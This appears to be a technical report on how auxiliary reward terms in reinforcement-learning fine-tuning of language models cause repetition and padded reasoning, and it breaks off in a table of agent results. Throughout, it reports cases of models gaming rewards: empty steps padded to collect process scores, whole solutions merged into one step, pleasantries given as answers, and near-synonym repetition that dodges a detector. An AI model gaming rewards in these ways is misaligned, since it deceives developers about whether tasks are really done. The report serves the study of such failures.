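# Side effects of auxiliary reward terms in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, with repetition as the main case

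## How an added reward term reaches the model

Many large language models go through reinforcement-learning fine-tuning late in their training. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. It first learns these probabilities from large amounts of existing text. In the reinforcement-learning stage, developers have the model answer a set of prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. For mathematics and code, the score is often an accuracy reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

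Developers usually want more than a correct final answer. They may also want every step of the reasoning to be sound, the response to be short, or the description of an image to be faithful. So they score the quality they want and add that score to the accuracy reward during training. Such an auxiliary reward term often works, but sometimes the model also picks up unwanted behaviour, most often repeating its own sentences, and sometimes its reasoning gets worse. Whether the added term is responsible depends on how training turns a score into a change in the model. Because of the arithmetic of that step, even a term with a small weight can have a large effect.

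### From a score to an update

A rollout is one complete response that the model produces during training. The reward is a single number that the training program attaches to it. Where there are several scores, the usual practice is to add them up with weights:

r = α·format + β·accuracy + γ·auxiliary

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a sum of this kind to train a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input. Its format score checks that the response puts its reasoning and its answer in the prescribed places, and its auxiliary score measures how much of the relevant content of the image the response gets right. Suppose the weights are α = 0.1, β = 1 and γ = 0.1 (invented numbers). A correct, well-formatted answer with no auxiliary score then earns 1.1, and a wrong, well-formatted answer with a full auxiliary score earns 0.2. With these weights, a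 full auxiliary score adds a tenth as much reward as a correct answer.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, points out that the standard procedure uses only the weighted sum of a rollout's scores. The update therefore treats two rollouts with the same total alike, even if their individual scores differ, and keeps no record of which term earned the reward.

Training algorithms update the model using the advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected a rollout (or a single token in it) scored. They use this instead of the raw reward because a reward of 1 gives little information on a question that the model always gets right, but a lot on one that it almost always gets wrong. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the rollout and a negative one lowers it. Advantages further from zero cause larger changes. Algorithms differ mainly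 in how they estimate the expected score.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second neural network, the value model, to predict from a partial response how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits each update by clipping, which removes any gain from moving a token's probability further in the same direction once it has changed by more than a fixed fraction since the model produced the response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the usual set-up, in which PPO also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token. The penalty grows as the model drifts away from a fixed earlier copy of itself, and is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Standard PPO on a language model therefore already includes an auxiliary reward term, which developers add to stop the model from over-optimising the main reward.

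*DeepSeekMath* went on to introduce the algorithm behind most of the cases that matter here, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A value model is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to train well when only the last token of a response receives a reward. GRPO does without one. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments) and takes the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is

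A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token in the rollout gets this same number. A useful step and a pointless restatement of it, side by side in one response, go up or down together. GRPO keeps the KL penalty but moves it out of the reward into a separate part of the training objective, so that it does not enter the advantages.

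### What a weight of 0.1 buys

Suppose all four rollouts in a group answer a hard question incorrectly, so each has an accuracy of 0. If one has an auxiliary score of 1, weighted at 0.1, and the others score 0, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.0433. The rollout with the auxiliary score gets an advantage of 0.075 / 0.0433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

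Now suppose there is no auxiliary term and one of the four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both ten times larger than before, but the advantages are exactly the same.

| Group of four rollouts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, no auxiliary term | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong, one earns the auxiliary score | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
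| One correct, a different one earns the auxiliary score | 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.72, −0.42, −0.65, −0.65 |

In the middle row a wrong answer gets the advantage that a solution to the problem would have earned. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5, again identically in the first two rows.)

The general derivation comes from Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained a small model without reference answers. A response earned its main reward by agreeing with the majority answer in its group of eight, and an auxiliary term with weight λ = 0.1 favoured some of the agreeing responses over others. When all eight agree, the main reward is the same constant for every response, and subtracting the mean removes it. Only the auxiliary scores b remain, with mean b̄ and standard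 deviation s:

A_i = λ(b_i − b̄) / (λs + ε) = (b_i − b̄) / (s + ε/λ)

Here ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁶ in their implementation, that prevents division by zero. λ cancels unless it is nearly as small as ε. With a spread of s = 0.5, λ would have to fall to about two millionths before the advantages shrank by half.

Gwak and Ritter designed their term to shift a reward by at most 0.05. The gap between agreeing and disagreeing responses was 2, so the term could never raise a disagreeing response's reward above an agreeing one's. However, this limit did not bound the advantages.

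In the third row of the table the weight does matter. One answer is correct, so accuracy varies within the group, and the 0.1 only raises the advantage of the wrong answer that earned it from −0.58 (the first row) to −0.42. That advantage would turn positive only if the weight exceeded one third. This is better protection, but it depends on the size of the group. With G rollouts, of which one is correct and one other earns the auxiliary score, the threshold is 1/(G − 1), so in a group of twelve or more a weight of 0.1 is already above it. In a group of sixteen, the correct rollout has an advantage of about 3.85 and the wrong one with the auxiliary score has 0.13. The second advantage is small but positive, so the update makes a wrong answer more likely even though the group contains a correct one.

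### How often accuracy is tied

This matters in practice because groups often tie on accuracy. If the model solves a question with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of a tie, with all G rollouts right or all G wrong, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, this is less than 1 per cent when p is 0.5, 43 per cent when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 92 per cent when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Ties are therefore common on questions that are easy or hard for the model, and a training set has plenty of both.

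*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in standard GRPO training on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per question, the rewards did not vary in 58.77 per cent of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late. Under a pure accuracy reward, such steps contribute nothing to the update, because the size of the GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) states this relationship as an identity for right-or-wrong rewards.

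Adding an auxiliary term to a run like that one lets the otherwise wasted steps update the model, provided the auxiliary scores differ within the group. In those steps, more than half of the total, the auxiliary scores alone determine which rollouts become more or less likely. If ties in the main reward grow more common during training, the auxiliary term gains influence even though its weight stays the same. A side effect that appears only late in a run would fit this pattern, but the pattern alone does not prove that the term caused it.

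*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to log the share of groups without any spread from the first step, and names as one remedy "a reward with a range". The diagnosis is sound. The remedy is double-edged, because a reward with a range is just what an auxiliary term supplies, and in a tied group the range is all there is to learn from. If it tracks something worth learning, the model gains. Gwak and Ritter found such a gain: their best auxiliary term raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over the same training without it. (One of the four benchmarks consisted of the thirty problems on which the model had trained, though without their answers.)

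The same difficulty arises in another form when every response in a group is correct. *APR* (2026), which concerns penalties on redundant text in long reasoning, notes that normalisation then cancels out the coefficient of the length penalty, so halving the coefficient has no effect in those groups. The penalty can also discourage correct answers when nearly all the responses are correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group in which 15 of 16 responses are correct. The average accuracy is 0.9375, so a correct response scores only 0.0625 above it. If that response's length penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than 0.0625, its advantage is negative.

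A length penalty also affects groups in which every answer is wrong. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) considers a group of two incorrect responses that differ only in length. The formula gives the shorter one +1 and the longer one −1, whether they differ by one token or a thousand, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, both wrong responses earn the same reward and this pressure disappears.

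The amplification also applies to noise. A rule-based accuracy reward is exact, but many auxiliary scores come from a judge model and fluctuate. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even very small reward differences into values of order one. This hurts when the rewards are noisy and close together. On mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, the same paper found that the division neither helped nor hurt. A developer can therefore run GRPO on accuracy alone without trouble from the division, and have problems only after adding a term scored by a judge model.

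Some variants of GRPO leave the division out. The first two rows of the table would then give 0.75 and 0.075 for the favoured rollout, so the weight would matter again. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GDPO* on a task in which a model learns to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Without the division, the model did as well on correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. Their own method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, is discussed with the other corrections.

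Liu and colleagues also report a more general failure of weights. When one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it, and even weighting the others much more heavily may not reverse this. Ties in the accuracy reward may partly explain this. On a question that the model cannot solve, no rollout earns the accuracy reward, but some rollout will usually be shorter or better formatted than the rest, so only the easier reward separates them. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that the weight on their visual score hardly mattered, and attributed this to GRPO's normalisation. However, a term affects training only while it varies within the group. Once every rollout has the right format, the format reward is constant, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

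The advantage sets the direction and scale of the push, but the actual change in the model also depends, as Gwak and Ritter stress, on the gradients, the clipping and the KL penalty, so equal advantages do not guarantee equal changes in behaviour. Still, the arithmetic shows that a small weight offers little protection when accuracy is tied across the group.

### Why repetition is easy to fall into

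An auxiliary term can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the rollouts. Repetition appears readily because language models tend to repeat themselves even before any of these rewards are applied.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied how the method of choosing each next token affects a language model's text. When they used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to search for the most probable continuation, the text looped. In one example, it repeated the name of a Mexican university until the passage ended. They also found that the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, long or short, and even for phrases made of random words.

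Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They gave a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles a sentence repeated up to a hundred times, and recorded the probability of each token at each repetition. They tested a thousand sentences from Wikipedia, a thousand from books and a thousand strings of random words. After a single repetition, more than 90 per cent of the token probabilities had risen. They kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off near a ceiling, and they rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. Immediate repetition of a whole sentence is rare in human writing, occurring at a rate of 0.02 per cent in the Wikipedia text.

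Both studies found the loops mainly when the model always picks the most probable text. Training rollouts usually come from random sampling, which Xu and colleagues explain helps because sampled text is less probable and a chance draw can break the copying. This protection may weaken during training, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded text more probable, and the model is more prone to repeat more probable sentences. I infer this weakening from their result, which they obtained on a model without any reinforcement learning.

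Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) attribute loops to the training data rather than to the feedback itself. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, they found a strong correlation between loops in a model's output and repetition in its training data, and they greatly reduced the loops by randomly hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training. They argue that the other explanations reduce to this one. For the purposes of this report, the two views are compatible, because a model may learn from its data how readily to copy and then copy its own output until it loops.

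Models that reason at length before they answer seem especially prone to looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping had become less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but severe looping has returned with reasoning models. Several models tuned to follow instructions still loop little. Reasoning models' chains of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) are full of backtracking and rechecking, which makes loops more likely. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) adds that loops tend to begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse, and that the model repeats ideas before it repeats wording.

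When the model gets stuck on a question, all its rollouts are likely to be wrong. They then receive the same accuracy reward, so the auxiliary term alone determines which rollouts are favoured. The groups with the most loops may therefore be the ones where accuracy has the least influence on that choice.

The behaviour that an auxiliary term rewards depends on how the term is calculated. For the visual score of Xiao and colleagues, a judging model receives a list of facts about the image and checks whether the response reflects each one. The score is the share of facts that pass. A response that states four facts out of five scores 0.8, and it still scores 0.8 if it states each of them six times, because the score does not penalize repetition. Repetition might even raise the score slightly if an unreliable judge misses a fact the first time but finds it when it is restated.

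An accuracy reward has no deduction for redundancy either, but a response that loops until it hits the length limit never reaches an answer, so its accuracy reward is 0. The same response can get its full visual score from the opening paragraph and keep it whatever follows. If the other rollouts are also wrong and describe the image less well, the looping response gets the large positive advantage, and GRPO applies that advantage to every token, including those in the loop. Xiao and colleagues observed more repetition when they added the visual score on its own, and they added a repetition penalty to the reward to counter it.

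### Reward hacking, honest costs and loops that were there before

Problems blamed on an auxiliary reward term, such as repetition or worse reasoning, can have at least three different causes, and the remedies have little in common.

The model may have engaged in reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score's designers wanted. For example, if a lenient judge gives credit for any confident description of an image, the model can learn to describe images confidently and score higher without becoming more accurate. Reward hacking shows up as a gap between the training score and an independent measure of the same quality. A stricter judge or a better definition of the score may close this gap, but a smaller weight on the reward term may not, for the reasons above.

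The term may also have worked as intended but reduced accuracy. Suppose a length penalty makes responses shorter, as it should, but the model answers fewer questions correctly because it now skips steps it needed. The model hasn't exploited a flaw in the score. The developers have traded accuracy for brevity, though they might not know how much accuracy they lost. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" loosely. Liu and colleagues apply it when an easy reward crowds out a harder one, even though a short response fairly earns a reward for being short. This report calls that a trade-off. Whatever the name, the evidence distinguishes the two cases, because in a trade-off an independent measure of the auxiliary quality improves while accuracy falls.

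The remaining possibility is that the repetition would have occurred anyway. Reasoning models loop under plain accuracy rewards, and language models looped before anyone trained them with such rewards. Suppose a model trained with a visual score falls into loops on 10 per cent of test questions. Judging the score's effect requires the rate for the same model, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, without the visual score. If that run loops on 9 per cent, the term accounts for about one point, and a better visual score will leave most of the looping in place. If it loops on 1 per cent, the term is the likely cause. The rate before any reinforcement learning is a poor substitute, because the accuracy reward may itself have lengthened the reasoning and made loops more common.

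The three can also occur together. A model may loop a little under any reward, loop more because a weak judge rewards restated facts, and lose accuracy because the loops use up the space it needed for the answer.

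## Rewards for each reasoning step

An accuracy reward gives 0 both to a solution that goes wrong only in its last line and to one that makes no sense from the start. To tell such solutions apart, developers train a process reward model, which scores each step, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be correct given the solution up to that point. Process reward models had proved useful for picking the best of many finished solutions, so adding their scores to the accuracy reward during training seemed an obvious next use. Doing so produced an early and unusually clear case of an auxiliary reward term causing a model to pad its reasoning.

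### Steps with nothing in them

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO on mathematics questions. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5. Each step also earned its score from the process reward model, with a weight of 1, whether or not the final answer was correct. They measured accuracy on the MATH test problems with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and with random sampling. An epoch is one pass through the training questions. Clip and Delta are two corrections, explained below.

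| Added to the accuracy reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Nothing | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| One learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
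| Step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on the accuracy reward alone raised greedy accuracy by almost six points. After one epoch with the step scores added, the model's accuracy was less than half what it had been before any training.

One response shows where the reward came from. The task was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and "Solve", none of which contains any mathematics. The process reward model scored these between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were only an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The rewards for the whole response came to 146.42, far more than the 5 points for a correct answer. No step can earn more than 1, so the response must have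 had more than 140 steps.

The high scores for empty steps probably result from how Gao and colleagues labelled the training data for the process reward model. For each step of a sample solution, a larger model continued from that point eight times, and the step counted as correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The label therefore shows whether the solution can still succeed. A step like "Understand pattern" doesn't prevent a right answer, so it counts as correct. The process reward model was not badly wrong about such steps by the standard it had learned, but the problem was that each one earned additional reward.

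The other runs help isolate the cause. The run on the accuracy reward alone used the same model and questions and did not degenerate. When a learned reward model scored the whole solution once, at the end, accuracy, response length and number of steps stayed about the same as in that run, so a learned score did no harm in itself. Length and step count rose sharply only when the model being trained received a score at every step.

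Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, only delayed the decline. The term still looked harmless after two epochs, when the run's accuracy was within a point of the accuracy-only run's. Accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch and was 12.36 by the fifth.

Greedy answers were right more often than sampled ones in every row of the table except the two degenerate runs, where sampled answers were right more often. This would fit Holtzman and colleagues' finding that always taking the most probable token makes loops more likely, although Gao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

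### Inserting repetition by hand

Gao and colleagues also checked directly, without hours of training, whether a reward favours padding. They inserted useless text into a correct solution and compared the total reward before and after. If the padded version scored higher, the reward favoured padding.

Their example was a word problem about a boy sharing 220 baseball cards with his five brothers. They padded the solution in three ways:

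- adding nonsense steps at the end, such as "Step done" and "Step end";
- repeating a step from the middle;
- repeating the last sentence, which states the answer.

With plain step scores, inserting nonsense steps or repeating a middle step raised the total far above the original solution's, and the total kept growing with more insertions.

Two simple remedies failed the same test. Subtracting a penalty for each step still left the padded versions ahead in all three cases once the last sentence was repeated enough times. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed when the last sentence was repeated. Dividing turns the sum into an average, and repeating any step that scores above the average raises it.

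A probe like this takes minutes and would have predicted the failure that occurred in training. But it tests only the kinds of padding that someone thought to insert, so a reward that passes may still favour other kinds.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections, which both limit what a solution can earn from its steps. Write r_k for the process reward model's score of step k, in a solution of K steps. Clip replaces the score with

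min(r_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses the difference. Delta pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

- r_k − r_(k+1) for every step before the last two;
- r_(K−1) for the last step but one;
- 0 for the last step, which the accuracy reward already covers.

In the sum of these rewards, every score except the first is added once and subtracted once. The step rewards for a whole solution therefore total r_1, however many steps it has.

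Suppose that one solution is correct and has four steps, another is wrong and has ten, and every step scores 0.9. With weights of 5 for a correct answer and 1 for each step, the totals are:

| Reward | Correct, four steps | Wrong, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step scores | 5 + 3.6 = 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Clip, with η = 0.9 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 |
| Delta | 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 | 0.9 |

With plain step scores, six extra steps at 0.9 each add more reward than a right answer with a weight of 5. Raising that weight to 50 would not help for long, because 56 extra steps would then be enough to exceed it, and the response above had more than 140.

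Clip also favours short solutions, because a step can lose reward but never gain any. Suppose a correct but unusual solution has nine steps, and the process reward model scores each at only 0.3. At a threshold of 0.9, each step loses 0.6, or 5.4 in all, and adding the accuracy reward brings the total to −0.4. A wrong one-line answer that scores 0.9 ends at 0. An accurate process reward model would rarely produce such a case, but these models are not always accurate, which is why the accuracy reward is used.

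In training, Clip alone finished slightly below the accuracy-only run on greedy decoding, Delta alone finished level with it, and the two together reached 31.44%. That is 0.86 points above the accuracy-only run, which used no process reward model, or 43 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. One standard error at this accuracy is about 0.65 points, so the result on this model alone is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, the combined correction beat the accuracy reward on four of the five, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and lost by 0.4 on the other. With random sampling, it won on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The step scores probably do add something, but the gain is small compared with the 19 points of accuracy lost when they were used uncorrected.

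### The circling bicycle

This problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

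Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe from this. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential. When an action leads from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. They proved that an added reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that no other form offers this guarantee for every task. With γ = 1, the bicycle loses by riding away exactly what it gains by riding back, and a full circle adds nothing.

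Plain step scores fail the condition because each empty step adds a positive reward that is never subtracted later. A model can therefore collect reward on every empty step, unlike the circling bicycle, which earned none while moving away from the goal.

Delta comes much closer to the form the theorem requires. Let a state be the question plus the steps written so far, set γ = 1, and let the potential after step k be −r_k, or 0 once the solution is finished. Then r_k − r_(k+1) is the potential after step k + 1 minus the potential after step k, as required. The reward for the second-to-last step also fits, because 0 − (−r_(K−1)) is r_(K−1). But the formula has no penalty for moving from the question to the first step, so r_1 remains in the total. The model can therefore increase its reward by starting with a step that scores well, even if a different first step would lead to the right answer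 slightly more often. Since r_1 is at most 1 and the reward for a correct answer is 5, this could lower accuracy on a question by at most 20 percentage points, and normally by far less.

The timing of the rewards matters more. Delta gives a reward of r_k − r_(k+1) at the end of step k, before the model has written step k + 1. PPO credits a token only with the reward that comes after it, so subtracting r_(k+1) lowers the credit for step k but not for step k + 1. Gao and colleagues derive that the credit for any step except the last is its own score plus the accuracy reward. If the theorem applied, the extra credit for a step would depend only on what came before it, and could not favour one way of continuing over another.

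Delta therefore does not meet the condition and leaves a weak incentive to pad. If the model is ready to state a correct answer and does so immediately, that step gets a credit of 5. If it first writes an empty step, scored at 0.9, and then states the same answer, the empty step gets a credit of 5.9. The total for the solution is the same either way, but PPO's update favours the empty step. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never positive and the empty step then gets at most 5. This may be why the combination did best, though its lead of 0.76 points over Delta alone is too small to confirm this.

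The remaining incentive did no visible damage in five epochs. It cannot accumulate as plain step scores can, because the credit for a step includes only one score. Departing from the theorem also has a use. A reward that met the condition exactly could speed up learning, but it could never make a well-scored step preferable to a badly scored one that led to the right answer equally often. Delta can make the well-scored step preferable, which is the purpose of step scores if one trusts them.

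### Counting only the worst step

Delta keeps the sum of the step scores but makes most of it cancel. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noted that developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score, so training on the sum optimizes a different objective from the one used for selection. Their method, PURE, instead values a solution by its lowest-scoring step, and later steps get no credit or blame from the process scores.

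In practice they approximate the minimum by reweighting each score:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

Lower scores get a larger share of the weight. At the paper's temperature of T = 0.1, the sum of the reweighted scores is close to the lowest score. Both solutions in the example above would get 0.9 from their steps, and inserting more steps scored 0.9 would not change that total.

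One of their training examples shows what the sum does to an individual solution. The question was to rotate a complex number about a point. The first three steps of the response set out a plan, and the other six carried it out, with errors. The process reward model in this experiment gave the wrong steps negative scores, but summing the scores from each step onwards gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solving steps negative credits, including one that the model had scored at 0.90. An update on these credits makes the model being trained plan more and solve less. Using the minimum instead of the sum gave all nine steps negative credits, with the largest at the first wrong step. An accuracy reward also lowers the probability of every step when the answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which step was wrong.

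Cheng and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. With sums, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30 per cent. Adding an accuracy reward on a tenth of the questions did not prevent the collapse. With minimum scores, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

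Only one of the three kinds of failure in the experiments involves too many steps. In that one, which the summed scores caused, the model plans but never solves the problem. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps, each with its own heading, about which identities to apply. The last step proposed adding the results together, but the model never gave a number.

Another failure came from the baseline, the expected reward that training subtracts to get an advantage. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average score per step, once for each remaining step. A solution with more steps then had more subtracted, even if its total score was the same. The software recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines and produced whole solutions as a single step, leaving no separate steps to score. They fixed this by computing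 the baseline over tokens.

In the remaining failure, the model answered mathematics questions with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone, even with minimum scores. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began around update 270, when the process reward rose and the accuracy reward, which the researchers recorded but did not use, fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the process reward model scoring each step from the text so far, which means it cannot detect that a harmless pleasantry is the entire response. Using the minimum score also favours fewer steps, because an added step can lower the minimum but never raise it, whereas a sum of positive scores favours more steps.

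Checking the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training questions was enough to prevent this. The model trained this way averaged 53.3 per cent on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for the accuracy reward alone and 49.3 for the process reward model alone. Most of this lead comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 questions, where the combined run scored 82.5 and the other two 60.0. That gap is nine questions, and it accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points over the accuracy reward. On the two other base models, the combination led the accuracy reward by 3.8 and 2.7 points, which makes a real gain more plausible. The runs with step scores also reached a given accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, in about 30 per cent of the updates that the accuracy reward alone needed. If that holds generally, faster training may be a better reason to use step scores than higher final accuracy.

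### When the repeated answer is right

PURE did not eliminate repetition. In a further run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores and kept the accuracy reward on a tenth of the questions. For 360 updates, training went well and every long, repetitive response was wrong. At update 361, some long, repetitive responses ended with an answer that the checker accepted. By update 365, the rewards and accuracy had collapsed. Responses of every kind then grew longer and more repetitive.

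When a repetitive response has the right answer, every repeated sentence receives credit for that answer. The process reward model could in principle have given repetition a lower score, but its training data contained no examples of it, and repeating a correct statement introduces no error. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the accuracy reward from any response in which a text-matching measure found heavy repetition, but this barely helped. The language model began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the measure missed and a penalty on repeated n-grams would also miss.

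It is hard to tell how much of this collapse the auxiliary term caused. The immediate trigger was the accuracy reward, which accepted the repetitive answers. Cheng and colleagues do not report the same run without the process scores, and models can fall into loops under an accuracy reward alone. The collapse is good evidence of how fast repetition spreads once it earns reward, but it only weakly indicates which term started it.

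### Averages and the number of steps

Gao and colleagues concluded that a solution's total reward from its steps must have an upper limit. Averaging the step rewards provides one. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of this kind in *ScalePRM*, but the number of steps still increased.

Their process reward model writes out its judgement of each step as correct or incorrect and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, in groups of sixteen, without reference answers. The verdict y, which is 1 or 0, takes the place of the accuracy reward. One version of the reward mixed in the share of steps judged correct, k out of n:

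r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

A response in the wrong format earned 0. During training, both the reward and the average number of steps rose steadily. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to the same problem, which asks for the number bases in which one two-digit number divides another. The model solved it correctly in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The longer solution opens with a statement about the need to understand the problem and its notation, then takes three steps to turn a two-digit number into an algebraic expression, which the shorter one does in one step.

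The gain from such splitting is small. If a solution has 20 steps and the process reward model marks two of them incorrect, k/n is 0.90. Splitting the sound steps until there are 40 steps in total, with the same two errors, raises k/n to 0.95 and the reward by 0.02. This gain matters when all sixteen solutions receive the same verdict, because GRPO's normalisation then cancels the weight of 0.4, and the differences in k/n alone decide the advantages. A solution without any marked errors gains nothing by splitting, since its share is already 1, but extra steps reduce the penalty for any error that the process reward model might mark.

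This version had the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried. Using the verdict alone gave an average of 41.13 per cent on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, an American competition. The best version averaged 44.0 per cent. It also took its reward from the verdict, but used the step judgements to choose which steps to update. It updated only the steps judged correct in solutions with a positive advantage, and only those judged incorrect in solutions with a negative advantage. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this version also made solutions longer. The process reward model found few errors in very long solutions, so nearly every step of a well-scored solution kept its positive advantage.

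They tested a method from earlier work, which failed in the opposite direction. It gives each step +1 if correct or −1 if wrong, divided by the number of steps. A five-step solution with one wrong step totals 0.6, and each correct step earns only 0.2. If the model puts the whole solution inside one pair of step markers and the process reward model accepts it, that single step earns 1. The model learned to do this, much as the model in PURE had stopped writing blank lines.

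In all of these cases, the model's output determines where each step ends. A reward that depends on the number of steps can therefore change without any change in the mathematics, and the reward formula determines whether the number goes up or down. The response may also change in ways unrelated to steps. When Rahman and colleagues dropped their format rules and rewarded only the final verdict, the model learned to append an easy problem that it could solve, and its accuracy on the benchmarks fell to near zero. In one response, it got a question about walking speed wrong, multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and then did the same multiplication again. The process reward model gave this response full marks.

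### An agent that kept looking

Later work applied step rewards to agents, models that work through a task by calling tools over many turns, with each turn treated as a reasoning step. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, to edit film trailers. The agent could inspect clips, sample frames and measure sound, and had at most 100 turns to deliver a file. The tasks were to select clips, put them in order, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions of a fixed sequence. The last task, called Fine Cut, took 87 turns on average before training, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

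The main reward was an outcome score between 0 and 1 for the delivered file, and a missing file scored 0. The auxiliary term came from a judge model that rated each turn −1, 0 or +1, averaged over three votes. Zhao and colleagues normalised the two separately and added the advantages:

A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

They computed A_process by comparing each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other rollouts for that task, so the ratings did not add up over a rollout, unlike in Gao and colleagues' work. Three runs of 50 updates differed only in λ. The first had no process term, the second kept λ at 0.5 throughout, and the third held it at 0.5 until update 20 and then lowered it to zero by update 30.

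| | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Selecting clips | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Trimming clips | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Turns per rollout | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per rollout | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Rollouts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

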